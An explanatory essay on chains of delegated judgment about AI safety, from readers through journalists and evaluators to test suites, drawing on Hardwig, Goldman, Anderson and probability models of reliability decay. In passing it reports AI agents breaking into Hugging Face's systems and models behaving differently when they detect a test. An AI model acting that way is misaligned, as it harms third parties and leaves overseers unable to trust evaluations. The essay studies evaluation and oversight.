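# Chains of delegated judgment, from laypeople through evaluators to superhuman AI

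## What a chain of delegated judgment is

A chain of delegated judgment is a series of parties in which each accepts the next one's verdict because it cannot check the matter itself. Each act of reliance is a link. Most people who hold a view on the safety of an advanced AI system formed it through such a chain. For example, a reader who wants to know whether a new frontier model (one of the most capable on the market) is safe to rely on cannot test it, so the reader trusts a journalist. The journalist cannot test it either and trusts an outside evaluator, a person or body that tests AI systems or a company's safety practices and reports the result. The evaluator trusts a test suite, a fixed set of questions and tasks, because someone once checked its answers.

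Real chains of this kind appeared in the news in the autumn of 2026. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* introduced the American broadcaster's audience to SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what AI models can do in biology, and its work on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. In December, SecureBio published results for a successor model in its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). On the Virology Capabilities Test, a set of difficult questions drawn from research and laboratory practice, the model scored about 61%, against a baseline of 21.6% for human experts.

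A reader who sees that number in a news story trusts the journalist to have chosen a competent evaluator and kept the finding's qualifications. The 61% excludes every question the model refused to answer, and SecureBio warns that the figure does not describe the help an ordinary user would get with the safeguards switched on. A short news story may well leave out both qualifications.

The journalist assumes that the evaluator knew how to test the model, had no reason to please the company and had enough time. NPR reported that SecureBio got four business days to test GPT-6 Astra, while a voluntary industry standard suggests at least 20.

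The evaluator has to assume that a model's test score predicts its behaviour outside the test. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how people might lose control of AI, told NPR that this is very difficult to ensure. Business Standard's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes how a model may answer a single question properly and still give harmful information after a user has changed the context step by step. The evaluator also depends on the company to release the same model it submitted for testing. SecureBio received GPT-6.2 Astra on 26 October 2026, got updated configurations on 6 November and delivered its final report on 13 November. OpenAI released the model on 17 November.

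If experts average 21.6% on the virology test, an expert picked at random would be a poor choice to check its answer key. The key can be right only if the people who settled each answer knew that particular question much better than their colleagues did.

Some links are easy to miss. In July 2026, OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and three outside researchers later investigated. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they said had "significantly worse judgment and reliability than human researchers", according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Anyone who trusted the investigators was therefore also trusting those agents, and could know this only because the investigators disclosed it.

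### Claims and certificates of competence

A chain can carry a claim about the system, such as "the model cannot do X", or a certificate of competence, such as "this evaluator is good". If someone later gets the model to do X, everybody along the chain can see that the claim was false. A certificate also covers verdicts that the evaluator has not yet given, so one bad verdict does not refute it. If the certificate is mistaken, people can accept a long run of mistaken claims before anyone withdraws it.

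Evaluators issue some certificates for themselves. SecureBio publishes a set of principles that it says it follows in every assessment, and presents them as an expansion of AEF-1, the voluntary standard of the AI Evaluator Forum, an industry group. These principles give a journalist reason to believe SecureBio's future reports on any model. How good that reason is depends on the quality of the standard and how closely SecureBio follows it.

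Other certificates come from the companies. In October 2026 Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, would get access much like an employee's, and listed expertise and independence among the things an evaluator needs. By picking METR on those grounds, Anthropic is in effect vouching for the organization that will judge it. The endorsement may still be right, since an AI company is well placed to know who tests models well, but it should count for less than the same endorsement from someone with nothing at stake.

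Anthropic also explains why the public cannot ask for the evidence. Some of the information relevant to its safety work would help malicious actors, and some is commercially sensitive. Without access to that information, even an outside virologist or engineer with all the necessary skill could not check the claim. The public therefore has to rely more on the certificate than it would in a field that publishes its data, where a skilled outsider can examine the claim directly.

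A person who certifies other people's competence, like the journalist in the example, is acting as a meta-expert. People rely on a meta-expert to identify experts, whether or not the meta-expert can answer the question. Philosophers have long asked how a layperson should choose between experts, or between meta-experts, and they usually start with Alvin Goldman's criteria.

### Functional trust and referral trust

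A family doctor can be very good at treating patients and a poor judge of surgeons. Her patients have seen her diagnose their illnesses correctly for years, so they have good reason to trust her about illnesses. That record is a much weaker reason to accept the surgeon she recommends, because she may never have watched the surgeon operate and may know them only because they trained together.

Research on online reputation distinguishes two kinds of trust that the patient might confuse. Functional trust is trust that a party is right about the matter itself, while referral trust is trust that a party is right about whom else to trust. Jøsang (2007), in *Trust and Reputation Systems*, explains them with a car repair. Alice needs a mechanic and asks Bob. Bob knows none, but he trusts Claire to know one, and Claire recommends Eric, whose work she has seen. Claire has functional trust in Eric,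 Bob has referral trust in Claire, and Alice has referral trust in Bob. Alice ends up with functional trust in Eric too, but only indirectly, because she has never seen his work.

Jøsang sets two conditions on such a derivation. The last link must be functional trust, and every earlier link must be referral trust. Each earlier party must also be trusted on the matter at the end of the chain. If Alice relies on Bob only as a babysitter, his confidence in Eric as a mechanic gives her no reason to rely on Eric. *Flow-based reputation with uncertainty* (2014) uses the same rule about the order of links and assumes that referral trust passes from one party to the next. These are conditions for a valid inference, and whether people observe them is an empirical question. The doctor's patients suggest that people might easily fail to do so.

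In the running example, the reader's evidence about the journalist is mostly functional, consisting of past stories that turned out to be accurate. But the reader needs evidence that the journalist can tell a good evaluator from a bad one. The journalist places both kinds of trust in the evaluator, who could deserve one and not the other. When SecureBio's own biologists question a model by hand, as they did for SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*, the journalist trusts their judgment of the model. When they report a benchmark score, the journalist also trusts their choice of benchmark.

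What the parties in the middle pass on also matters. Bob can pass Claire's recommendation to Alice unaltered, or he can use it to form his own opinion of Eric and pass on that opinion instead. Jøsang prefers the unaltered recommendation, because a derived opinion can create problems for whoever has to combine it with other opinions. A journalist who writes "the model is safe" passes on a derived opinion, so the reader can no longer separate the evaluator's finding from the journalist's confidence in the evaluator.

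### How the regress can end

Deciding whether a judge is reliable also takes judgment. A reader who doubts the journalist can consult a media critic, but then has to judge whether the critic is reliable. Philosophers call such a series a regress. It must stop at an anchor, run in a circle, or go on without end.

An anchor is the point where the chain relies on something people can check directly instead of on another judge. For Eric the mechanic, it is whether the car runs. For the virology test, it could be a laboratory result that settles the answer to a question. An anchor usually supports a narrower conclusion than people draw from it. A correct answer key can establish that the model got 61% of the questions right, but not how dangerous a model with that score is.

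Anchors are also easy to confuse with places where people merely stopped asking. Jøsang describes security protocols as ways of moving trust from "where it exists" to "where it is needed", and it exists in the protocol's initial assumptions. The reader can't tell from their end of the chain whether anyone has checked those assumptions.

Circles form when reputations depend on one another. Suppose that journalists quote an evaluator because AI companies work with it, and the companies work with it because journalists quote it. Everyone can point to someone else's confidence, but no one has examined the evaluator's work. Jøsang proposes that people make recommendations only from first-hand experience. He allows exceptions for systems that limit how much weight any one source can give to others. PageRank, Google's method for ranking web pages, is one such system, and it can calculate scores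 even when pages link to each other in loops. But such scores measure standing within the network, so a bad evaluator can still score highly.

People stop checking the checkers when they run out of time or patience, and then assume that the last party they reached is reliable. How much each additional check adds before then depends on how reliable the checkers are and whether they make the same mistakes.

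### When the system is better than every human judge

In familiar chains of delegated judgment, someone near the far end knows about as much as whoever is being judged. A patient cannot assess a surgeon, but another surgeon can, and good referrals bring the patient closer to that person. Once an AI system surpasses every human judge in a field, even the best human expert is in much the same position as a layperson, and no referral leads to someone who can reliably tell whether the system's answer is right by looking at it.

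People can still check results that are easier to verify than to produce. They can wait to see what happens, or look at the system's record on questions whose answers they know. They can also use a second AI system as a judge, but that system must then be judged too. A track record is less useful for judging a model than for judging a surgeon, because a model may behave differently when it detects a test. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, wrote in a statement quoted by NPR that models have become so aware of their situation that evaluators are losing the ability to observe how models behave when the models believe no one is watching.

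Mathematics offers the clearest case so far. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had developed it with the company's model Claude. Alpöge had steered the project towards a promising approach, but he said Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line", in a note quoted by Mint's *Two separate maths groups confirm Anthropic’s Levent Alpöge solved the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). James Maynard, a Fields medallist, said that no human yet fully understands the proof, as International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reported. The Lean and Mathlib communities nonetheless expressed full confidence in it a day after its release, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), because computer programs had checked it.

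The evidence from biology is mixed. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 61% on the virology test, far above the expert baseline, but the questions had fixed answers. Earlier in 2026, SecureBio's specialists worked through technical problems with GPT-5.6 Sol and found it still needed human input because of its "limitations in judgement and perspective". Astra may have fewer of these limitations, but a knowledge test would not show whether it does.

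In office work, errors are still common and people can often find them. In a test on real spreadsheets and reports, GPT-6.2 Astra answered 62.5% of the questions correctly on all five attempts, according to OpenAI figures in International Business Times' *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026). This is a strict measure, and without a human score for comparison, we can't tell from it whether the model is better or worse than an analyst. One task was to calculate California's Medicaid spending on medical transport from the programme's expenditure reports, and a person with the same reports can redo that sum. A claim that an AI is "better than the experts" therefore needs a stated scope, as Alice's trust in Bob did.

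### The kinds of evidence

No one has observed a whole chain from a layperson to a superhuman system, so the evidence on how much reliability is preserved has to be combined from several disciplines. Philosophers can work out what a layperson would need in order to recognise an expert, but not how often laypeople have it. Mathematicians can calculate exactly how errors accumulate, but they need measurements of how reliable each link is and whether the judges tend to err on the same cases. Economists can account for what the parties stand to gain, which a formula for error leaves out.

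Experiments and surveys record whom people believe, but the experts at the end of the chain are mostly human. The failures of credit rating agencies before 2008, and of the firms that vouch for the identity of websites, show long chains under commercial pressure with real losses. Those chains also included no party whose work was beyond human judgment. Experiments with AI judges can set a weaker judge over a stronger system, but the experimenters need the right answers to score the judges, so they can only use questions that someone can already settle. The record of AI evaluation in 2025 and 2026 covers the systems that readers want to know about, but it is short. Business Standard noted in November 2026 that much of the testing still takes place inside the companies that build the models.

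## Philosophical arguments on how laypeople can judge experts

In *Epistemic Dependence*, Hardwig (1985) argued that a person can have good reasons to believe a claim without having evidence for it. According to his principle, if B has good reasons to believe that A has good reasons to believe a claim, then B has good reasons to believe the claim too. He rejected the traditional view that a person has good reason to believe a claim only if they have evidence for it. By that standard, most people who believe that smoking causes lung cancer do so without good reason, because few of them have read the studies.

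B's reasons for believing the claim are unusual because they concern A rather than the claim itself. B might know that A has spent years investigating the matter, but learning this does not strengthen the case for the claim. If another expert rejects the claim, A's evidence counts against that expert's evidence, but B's confidence in A does not.

Hardwig defended the principle by arguing that if only evidence could make a belief rational, people would become less rational as their society learned more, which he considered paradoxical. He believed in relativity, for example, but after struggling with first-year calculus he doubted that he could ever follow the mathematics behind it. Most people are in this position about much of what they believe. Hardwig concluded that a layperson who acknowledges someone as an expert cannot rationally refuse to defer to them.

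### Applying Hardwig's principle more than once

When a doctor recommends a cardiologist, the patient can ask other physicians about the cardiologist. Hardwig extended his formula to cover such cases by adding a third person, C, between B and A, so that B has good reasons to think that C is justified in trusting A's grounds for the claim. When someone reads a news story about an AI model, the reader is B, the journalist is C, and the evaluator is A. If the journalist has good reasons to believe that the evaluator has good reasons for the claim, then by Hardwig's principle the journalist has good reasons to believe it. A reader with good reasons to believe all this about the journalist can apply the principle again and believe the claim too, and the same step can be repeated for a chain of any length.

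However, trust at each link needs its own reasons, and the reader may have only weak reasons for trusting the journalist's choice of evaluator. Even good reasons fall short of proof, so small doubts at each link can add up to serious doubt about the claim.

Hardwig added that a chain of appeals to authority is sound only if it ends with someone who has the evidence. If the evaluator invented its results, the journalist and the reader would have the same reasons for trust as before and could both be rational, yet nobody in the chain would have any evidence for the claim. Repeating the principle can therefore show that the reader's belief is reasonable, but not that anyone in the chain has the evidence.

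Hardwig thought that a layperson who asks the right questions might catch the more obvious quacks, but would generally need a doctor's knowledge to confirm that a doctor is incompetent. He took comfort in thinking that even a lesser expert's opinion is better than a layperson's, but this helps only people who have found a real expert.

### Goldman's novice and two experts

In a later paper, Hardwig described a layperson's trust in experts as blind. In *Experts*, Goldman (2001) thought this was too pessimistic. A listener who hears a stranger state an unfamiliar, sophisticated mathematical proposition has more reason to believe it if the stranger is a mathematics professor than a nine-year-old. Goldman asked whether this kind of evidence could settle a harder case, in which a novice has to decide which of two apparent experts to believe when they contradict each other.

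A third expert could use their own views to judge what the two experts say, but a novice has no views on the subject, or none they trust enough to use. Goldman listed five other sources of evidence: the arguments the two experts give, the agreement of other experts, appraisals by meta-experts, the two experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

Novices have difficulty using arguments to judge experts because much of what experts say is esoteric, meaning that novices have no way of knowing whether it is true. They can check only exoteric statements, those outside the special field. Goldman suggested using the arguments indirectly. If Anna answers every objection Ben raises and Ben cannot answer any of hers, a novice who can't judge the answers might still infer that Anna knows more. She may also answer faster and more smoothly, but Goldman gave this little weight, since skilled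 debaters and well-coached witnesses do the same.

Appraisals by meta-experts include degrees and professional accreditation. Goldman assumed that established authorities certify people who have mastered the methods and accept the facts that those authorities consider fundamental. A credential therefore shows that its holder agrees with the certifiers, who may be wrong. Goldman cited Robyn Dawes, who argued that the expertise of mental health professionals was very much in doubt despite their credentials.

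Novices can often find out about interests that might bias an expert. Goldman cited a 1999 study of published research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofits reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. Bias need not explain the whole gap, because companies may choose to fund studies of their most promising drugs. A bias that a whole field shares is much harder for an outsider to notice. For example, if researchers across a field habitually exaggerate the strength of their evidence to attract funding, none of them has much reason to point it out.

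### When another expert's agreement adds nothing

An expert can have more supporters than a rival without giving a novice more reason to believe him. Goldman's example is a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. The followers are exactly as reliable as the guru, because they hold the same opinions, but a novice who has heard the guru learns nothing more from hearing them.

Goldman proved this with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. Let H be the disputed claim, X the fact that one expert believes it and Y the fact that another expert believes it too. The strength of X as evidence is a ratio, which compares how likely the expert is to believe the claim if it is true with how likely they are to believe it if it is false:

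P(X | H) / P(X | not H)

When both experts believe the claim, the ratio becomes:

[P(X | H) / P(X | not H)] × [P(Y | X and H) / P(Y | X and not H)]

The right-hand bracket contains everything the additional expert contributes. A blind follower is certain to agree whether or not the claim is true, so the bracket is 1 divided by 1 and the total does not change. Someone who agrees only 40% of the time also adds nothing if that rate is the same whether the claim is true or false. Goldman called such a person a non-discriminating reflector.

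Suppose an expert accepts a claim 80% of the time if it is true and 20% of the time if it is false. The expert's acceptance then has a likelihood ratio of 4, so a novice who began at even odds should become 80% confident in the claim. If a colleague of the same quality independently reaches the same view, the combined ratio rises to 16 and the novice's confidence to 94%. If the colleague would instead agree 90% of the time when the expert was right and 60% of the time when the expert was wrong, the combined ratio rises only to 6 and the confidence to 86%. A thousand non-discriminating reflectors, who would agree with the expert whether the expert was right or wrong, would leave the novice's confidence at 80%.

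A second expert's agreement adds evidence for a claim only if that expert had some chance of noticing any mistake the first one made. The second expert might have run a separate experiment, or heard the first expert's reasons and looked hard for flaws without finding any. Ten newspapers that repeat an evaluator's finding add no evidence unless one of their reporters might have noticed an error.

Being right is also different from being a useful additional source. Grundmann, in a chapter also titled *Experts*, describes Max, who knows no advanced mathematics but is close friends with a world-famous mathematician, Andrew. Andrew answers any question Max asks, so Max is almost always right. Grundmann uses the case to show that a person can have reliable beliefs without being an expert. Asking Max would help someone who can't reach Andrew, but it would add nothing for someone who has already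 asked Andrew.

Goldman concluded that a small group of independent experts can outweigh a larger group who depend on one another. The philosopher John Pollock suggested to him that novices could assume independence unless they had evidence against it. Goldman disagreed, because people in the same field have very often learned from the same third person. Novices therefore need to know how a consensus came about, which they cannot learn just by seeing that one exists.

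### The eclipse and the end of the chain

Goldman argued that novices can use an expert's track record even if they couldn't judge the expert's answers when they were given, because a statement can be esoteric for a person at one time (they can't check it) and exoteric at another (they can). In 2000, ordinary people could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but people in the street there on that day will be able to see for themselves. A novice who repeatedly sees someone get such predictions right can infer that this person has real expertise, without learning any astronomy.

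Laypeople can also judge repairs by their results. Someone who doesn't know how to fix an air-conditioning system can still tell that it works again after the engineer has left. Repeated successes of this kind are unlikely to be luck, because there are so many possible answers. A doctor, for example, has to choose among tens of thousands of medicines.

Goldman's five sources differ in how much a novice can check without help:

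| Source of evidence | What the novice can check | What the novice must take on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Arguments | Who answers whose objections | Whether the answers are correct |
| Agreement of other experts | How many people take each side | Who is an expert, and how independently they reached their views |
| Appraisal by meta-experts | Who holds which degree or post | Whether the people who awarded it judge well |
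| Interests and biases | Who paid for the work | Whether the money affected the result |
| Track record | Whether past predictions came true | Whether past success carries over to the present question |

Agreement among experts and appraisals of an expert lengthen the chain, since the novice has to rely on more people. Examining experts' arguments and interests need not add a link, but the novice then learns about a debate or a source of funding and still can't check the claim. A track record can end the chain, because the novice sees directly that the expert was right in past cases. The novice still has to infer that the expert is right this time.

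Goldman suggested that once novices have verified a few experts by their track records, they can also trust the people those experts train or recommend. But relying on a recommendation requires referral trust, which a good record of predictions does not justify. Goldman acknowledged part of this problem when he wrote that some experts are better than others at passing on their expertise. He also admitted that novices often can't get the records. A juror, for example, cannot look up how often each expert witness has been right.

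### Anderson's criteria for judging scientists

Anderson argued that democratic policies can be legitimate even when the citizens voting on them cannot assess their scientific basis, if those citizens can reliably judge whether trustworthy scientists agree. Her test case was human-caused global warming.

In *Democracy, Public Policy, and Lay Assessments of Scientific Testimony*, Anderson (2011) set out criteria for laypeople to judge a scientist's expertise, honesty and epistemic responsibility. To judge expertise, a citizen can look up credentials, which Anderson arranged in a hierarchy. A doctorate outranks a master's degree, an active researcher outranks someone who has only a doctorate, and winners of major grants and awards rank higher still. Signs of dishonesty include fraud in earlier work, misrepresenting opponents and picking only the favourable evidence. Epistemic responsibility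 means answering to other inquirers. If a scientist ignores colleagues who ask for justification, a citizen has grounds for suspicion even without understanding the dispute.

Honesty and responsibility are better for ruling people out than for choosing among those who remain because, as Grundmann points out, non-experts can also be honest and impartial. Laypeople can also struggle to assess these qualities in practice. *Second-Order Assessment of Scientific Expert Claims and Sharing Epistemic Burdens* illustrates this difficulty with a suspended Ebola vaccine trial in Ghana, and proposes that scientists share the work by helping the public assess them.

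Anderson relied heavily on consensus, which Grundmann considers circular. Agreement is good evidence only when it is among experts, so a layperson who uses it to find the experts must already know who the experts are. Grundmann proposes starting from membership of the scientific community instead. When science works properly, the community admits trained people, lets them compete openly and rewards them for criticising one another. Laypeople can therefore treat its members as experts in a minimal sense and then follow the consensus among them.

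Laypeople should stop trusting scientific experts by default if they learn that scientific institutions have broken science's rules, as happened under Lysenkoism, the officially imposed biology of the Soviet Union. Grundmann thinks they may need journalists to find this out. Their default trust therefore depends on an institution's procedures, and checking those procedures adds another link to the chain of delegated judgment.

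### How track records can mislead

Even a perfect set of track records can lead people to the wrong experts. In *Track Records*, Huang built a computer model in which simulated scientists try to work out how often a coin lands heads, choosing among six possibilities from never to always. At each step, each scientist tosses the coin once and revises their opinion, with some random error. They can also consider the average opinion of the colleagues with the best records so far. Each scientist's record, which everyone can see, is the average score of their past forecasts. A scientist who gave heads a 30% chance scores 0.91 if the coin lands tails and 0.51 if it lands heads.

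Huang first let the scientists rank one another but form opinions only from their own tosses. As the records grew, the most recognised scientists turned out to be the most accurate. She then let them adopt the opinions of their top-ranked colleagues as well. Average accuracy fell, and recognition became a much weaker guide to who was accurate.

Early on, some scientists have good track records through luck. Their colleagues consult them, and their errors spread. By the time the track records are long enough to be informative, the scientists' opinions are so similar that the records can't separate good scientists from bad ones. For example, if a coin lands heads 70% of the time, forecasts of 70% and 72% will score almost the same.

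Accuracy improved greatly when Huang made the scientists wait until the 51st toss before consulting anyone, but only modestly when half of them chose their advisers at random. Neither remedy is easy to apply outside the model. Many fields produce few predictions to wait for, and it is unclear who would volunteer to choose at random, since each scientist does better individually by listening to colleagues with good records.

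The model contains no novices, but they would suffer indirectly, by trusting whichever scientists the community recognises. Part of the damage is less serious than it looks, because when everyone holds nearly the same opinion it matters little whom a novice picks, but the loss of accuracy matters more. Huang notes that Bruner and Holman (2022) reached a more optimistic result with a similar model, in which scientists learned slowly whom to consult and saw only the results of those they had consulted. Her findings count against short track records and those that experts built up while copying one another, but not against the record of someone who made many predictions independently. The copied records raise a version of Goldman's problem with agreement.

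### Whether the criteria already require expertise

Levy (2024) makes a more general objection in *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*. He argues that novices lack the expertise needed to apply Goldman's and Anderson's criteria well, though he agrees that the criteria pick out good experts when people do apply them well.

In a debate on climate change, a well-prepared industry spokesperson may come across better than a climatologist. To know whether scientists agree for the right reasons, a novice would have to know how much they ought to rely on one another. Some reliance is healthy, since a biologist has to take much of evolutionary theory on trust, but the right amount varies by field. Novices can't settle persistent disputes by comparing credentials either, because both sides usually have them. For example, Frederick Seitz, an ally of the campaigners who cast doubt on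 mainstream science, had been president of the US National Academy of Sciences. A novice who turns to meta-experts must still decide which of them to trust.

Levy also doubts that track records help as much as Goldman hoped. If a car's new brake pads work, its owner knows that the mechanic can fit brake pads, but not that the old ones needed replacing. To check that, the owner would need to compare many drivers randomly assigned to mechanics. When the records are plain enough for anyone to read, people tend to settle a dispute quickly, so, in Levy's words, "were the criterion useful, we'd already have used it by now".

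Levy concludes that the criteria for judging experts extend trust people already have, but cannot give it a foundation. A reader who trusts mainstream universities will trust the experts they employ, while a reader who trusts other institutions will use the same criteria and arrive at different experts. People usually end up with bad experts because they began with bad sources, not because they were careless. Levy therefore expects little from advice to novices and would rather change their surroundings so that the visible signs of reliability are accurate. He compares this with the trade associations and stock exchanges that developed when buyers could no longer know every seller personally.

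Grundmann's proposal to start from science does not fully answer Levy, because it works only for people who already trust scientific institutions. Goldman has a better reply, since he claimed only that novices can sometimes verify an expert for themselves, not that they could resolve every dispute. Levy's own examples are compatible with this, since a driver can tell that the brakes work. Levy's argument is strongest for disputes that have lasted for years because nobody has found an outcome that both sides accept, and people often want guidance most on these disputes.

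Giubilini, Gur-Arie and Jamrozik (2025) argued that people have expert authority only if the public regards them as experts. Watson (2025) disagreed, partly about whether laypeople can evaluate experts' claims and whether transparency is enough to create trust.

### Applying the criteria to AI sources

Levy uses ChatGPT as an example of a track record that a novice can judge. He has little hope of understanding how a language model works, but he can easily see when it breaks down and produces nonsense. But a model can also fail by giving a fluent answer that is false. In *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents*, Marchal, Chan and colleagues (2026) warn that current models are persuasive partly because they sound logical and authoritative even when they are making things up.

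Marchal and colleagues draw on Hardwig, Goldman and Anderson to ask when people should trust AI systems that seek out and spread knowledge with little supervision. They want such systems to show competence, to make claims that others can prove wrong, and to behave honestly and with intellectual humility. They do not go through Goldman's list, but much of what they write bears on it. They work at Google DeepMind and Google Research, and under Goldman's fourth criterion readers should consider that their employer builds such systems.

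Agreement is the least reliable sign of expertise when the experts are AI systems. AI agents can learn from one another's output, and several of them can produce content that falsely appears to come from independent sources. Many systems also learn from overlapping data and pursue similar goals, so their errors are likely to be correlated. A user who gets the same answer from three chatbots may have learned little more than from asking one, for the reason Goldman gave about the guru's followers.

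An AI model's arguments can be unreliable because the model may write a plausible explanation for an answer it had already reached, whereas a human expert's stated reasons are usually some guide to how they reached their view. Marchal and colleagues would require an AI system to give a faithful account of its evidence and reasoning, and to state the conditions under which its conclusion would no longer hold. A layperson may be able to check whether one of those conditions has been met, even if the rest of the account is too technical to follow.

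Anderson's criterion of honesty can be applied to AI systems in an altered form. Philosophers disagree about whether these systems have beliefs or intentions, so it is unclear whether a model can be sincere. Marchal and colleagues set this question aside and look at behaviour. They hold that if a system reliably avoids false statements and admits what it does not know, it does the job of an honest expert, whatever happens inside it. A single conversation reveals little about this reliability, so most users would have to rely on someone who has tested the system many times.

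Marchal and colleagues propose that experts in each field supervise tests of competence and agree on the scores a system must reach before its release. This resembles a track record, but it adds the experts to the chain, and those experts need to know the right answers. Marchal and colleagues expect that once AI systems begin to know more than people in important areas, evaluators will move from checking whether the answers are accurate to checking whether the reasoning is plausible, testable and consistent.

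Laypeople can't judge theories well by their plausibility because, as Grundmann notes, they often find true scientific theories completely counterintuitive. Consistency is not enough either, since a false theory can be consistent. Testability is more useful to them because a test can make an esoteric claim exoteric, meaning that laypeople can check it themselves. For example, anyone can see whether a predicted eclipse happens, and someone who cannot follow how an AI system designed a new battery can still measure how long it holds its charge.

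## The mathematics of reliability along a chain

Hardwig warned that small doubts at each link of a chain can add up to serious doubt about the claim at the end. In the 1690s, scholars tried to calculate how quickly this happens, because Christians depended on testimony that people had been passing on for more than sixteen centuries. If a report loses some credibility each time someone repeats it, the Gospels might eventually become impossible to reasonably believe. In *Theologiae Christianae Principia Mathematica* (1699), the Scottish mathematician John Craig estimated that this would happen around the year 3150.

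Hooper, a clergyman, was more hopeful in *A Calculation of the Credibility of Human Testimony* (1699), which he published anonymously. Edmund Gibson, who sent the paper to the *Philosophical Transactions*, complained that a recent article there had given an advantage to deists and atheists.

Hooper measured credibility in money. Suppose a man hears that someone has given him £1,200, and he would pay up to £200 to insure himself against the report being false. The report is then worth £1,000 to him, so its credibility is five-sixths of certainty. If it reaches him through a second, equally credible reporter, its credibility falls to five-sixths of five-sixths, about 69%, and a third reporter lowers it to 58%. Hooper noticed that a future payment loses present value in the same way with each year of delay. At 6% interest, a sum due in twelve years is worth about half as much today, so if each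 reporter passes on 100/106 of the certainty, about half is left after twelve reporters.

Hooper thought that writing greatly slowed the decay. If a story is retold every 20 years and loses 6% of its credibility each time, half is gone after 240 years. A written copy might lose only 1% and last a century before anyone had to copy it again, so the same loss would take 7,000 years. Writing helps because each link loses less and a given period needs fewer links.

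More than a century later, Laplace, in *Concerning the Probabilities of Testimonies*, imagined a report of an event passing through a chain of twenty witnesses, each with a credibility of nine-tenths. He found that the probability of the event falls below one-eighth, and compared the effect to looking at an object through many panes of glass.

The product of the credibilities is the chance that every witness passed the report on faithfully. It leaves out the possibility that someone garbled the report and the event happened anyway. If the product is treated as the probability of the event, a value below one-eighth means that the event almost certainly did not happen. But a worn-out rumour is no evidence against an event, so someone who learns that a story has passed through a thousand unreliable people should ignore it and return to what they believed before.

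### Hume's regress

David Hume applied similar reasoning to a single mind in *A Treatise of Human Nature*. A person who judges something to be probable should become less confident because their judgment is fallible. But this correction is also a fallible judgment, so it needs correcting too. Hume thought each new doubt must weaken the belief further, "till at last there remain nothing of the original probability".

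Hume wanted to show that reasoning alone could not keep people's beliefs in place. He did not expect his readers to believe nothing because, as *Notes on Hume's Treatise* explains, he thought that doubts about doubts were too strained and unnatural to have much influence on the mind.

The argument fails even as an account of what reason requires, and *Hume's Pivotal Argument* (2018) suggests that the flaw becomes obvious once someone tries it on a specific example. Suppose a woman has added up a column of figures and thinks her total is 90% likely to be right, but is only 90% sure that 90% is the correct estimate. By Hume's reasoning, her confidence should drop, and multiplying the two figures gives 81%. But she also has to consider what the correct estimate would be if 90% is wrong. If it would be 70%, her confidence should be:

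0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.7 = 0.88

If it is 98%, the same sum gives 0.91, so doubting her estimate should make her slightly more confident. Her confidence should fall to 81% only if her total is certain to be wrong whenever her estimate is wrong.

Atkinson and Peijnenburg (2017), in *Fading Foundations*, trace Hume's mistake to a missing term. The rule of total probability, which gives the probability of a claim A that depends on another claim B, has two terms:

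P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Hume used only the first term. The twentieth-century philosophers C. I. Lewis and Bertrand Russell made the same mistake when they argued that a chain of merely probable claims must rest on something certain. Russell admitted the error in 1949, after Hans Reichenbach pointed it out in a letter. Lewis doubted that the second term made any difference and challenged Reichenbach to prove that the probability could settle at a value above zero.

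W. V. Quine found a different gap in Hume's argument. Even if a person did have to multiply, the product need not shrink to zero. If the successive doubts are 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the remaining probability approaches one half. Atkinson and Peijnenburg accept Quine's arithmetic but consider it irrelevant, because the person should not simply multiply.

### Two models of a finite chain

Multiplication is still correct when every link has to hold. If four parties are each right 95% of the time and their failures are independent, the chance that none of them fails is:

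0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.81

This is the relevant figure for someone who, like Hardwig, wants the whole chain to be sound, not just a belief that happens to be true. It assumes that the parties fail independently. If all four fail on the same 5% of cases, the whole chain holds 95% of the time. Correlated errors therefore make such a chain more reliable, although they are harmful when people use several judges to check one another.

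A reader who only wants the right answer needs a different mathematical model. Suppose the question is whether an AI model is dangerous. Each party hears yes or no from the previous one, then passes on that answer with probability p and the opposite answer otherwise. If two parties make a mistake, the second mistake cancels the first.

Let a(n) be the chance that the answer is right after n links. It is right if it was right before and the latest party kept it, or if it was wrong before and the latest party reversed it:

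a(n) = p × a(n−1) + (1 − p) × (1 − a(n−1))

Subtracting one half from both sides gives:

a(n) − 1/2 = (2p − 1) × (a(n−1) − 1/2)

So each link multiplies the chain's advantage over a coin toss by 2p − 1. The first party in the chain starts from the truth, so a(0) is 1, and therefore:

a(n) = 1/2 + (2p − 1)^n / 2

For links that are right 95% of the time, 2p − 1 is 0.9, and the two models give these results:

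| Number of links | Chance that every link holds | Chance that the final answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.90 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.66 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.44 | 0.59 |
| 32 | 0.19 | 0.52 |

The two columns are close for short chains and diverge for longer ones, because a long chain almost certainly contains an error but can still give the right answer by luck. At 32 links, the answer is right only slightly more than half the time.

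Even when links differ in accuracy, the chain's advantage over a coin toss is the product of 2p − 1 for each link, so one poor link can make a chain of otherwise excellent links unreliable. Three links that are right 99% of the time and one that is right 60% of the time give a final accuracy of 59%. Making the three good links perfect would raise this only to 60%, so nearly all the benefit has to come from improving or removing the bad one.

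Both models treat p as a fixed number. When a human judges an AI system, p probably falls as the capability gap grows, and researchers who model nested oversight estimate the drop from differences in Elo. The second model also assumes that parties are equally likely to miss a danger and to raise a false alarm. An evaluator that wants to keep a client might be far more likely to miss a danger, and its warnings would then deserve more trust than its reassurances.

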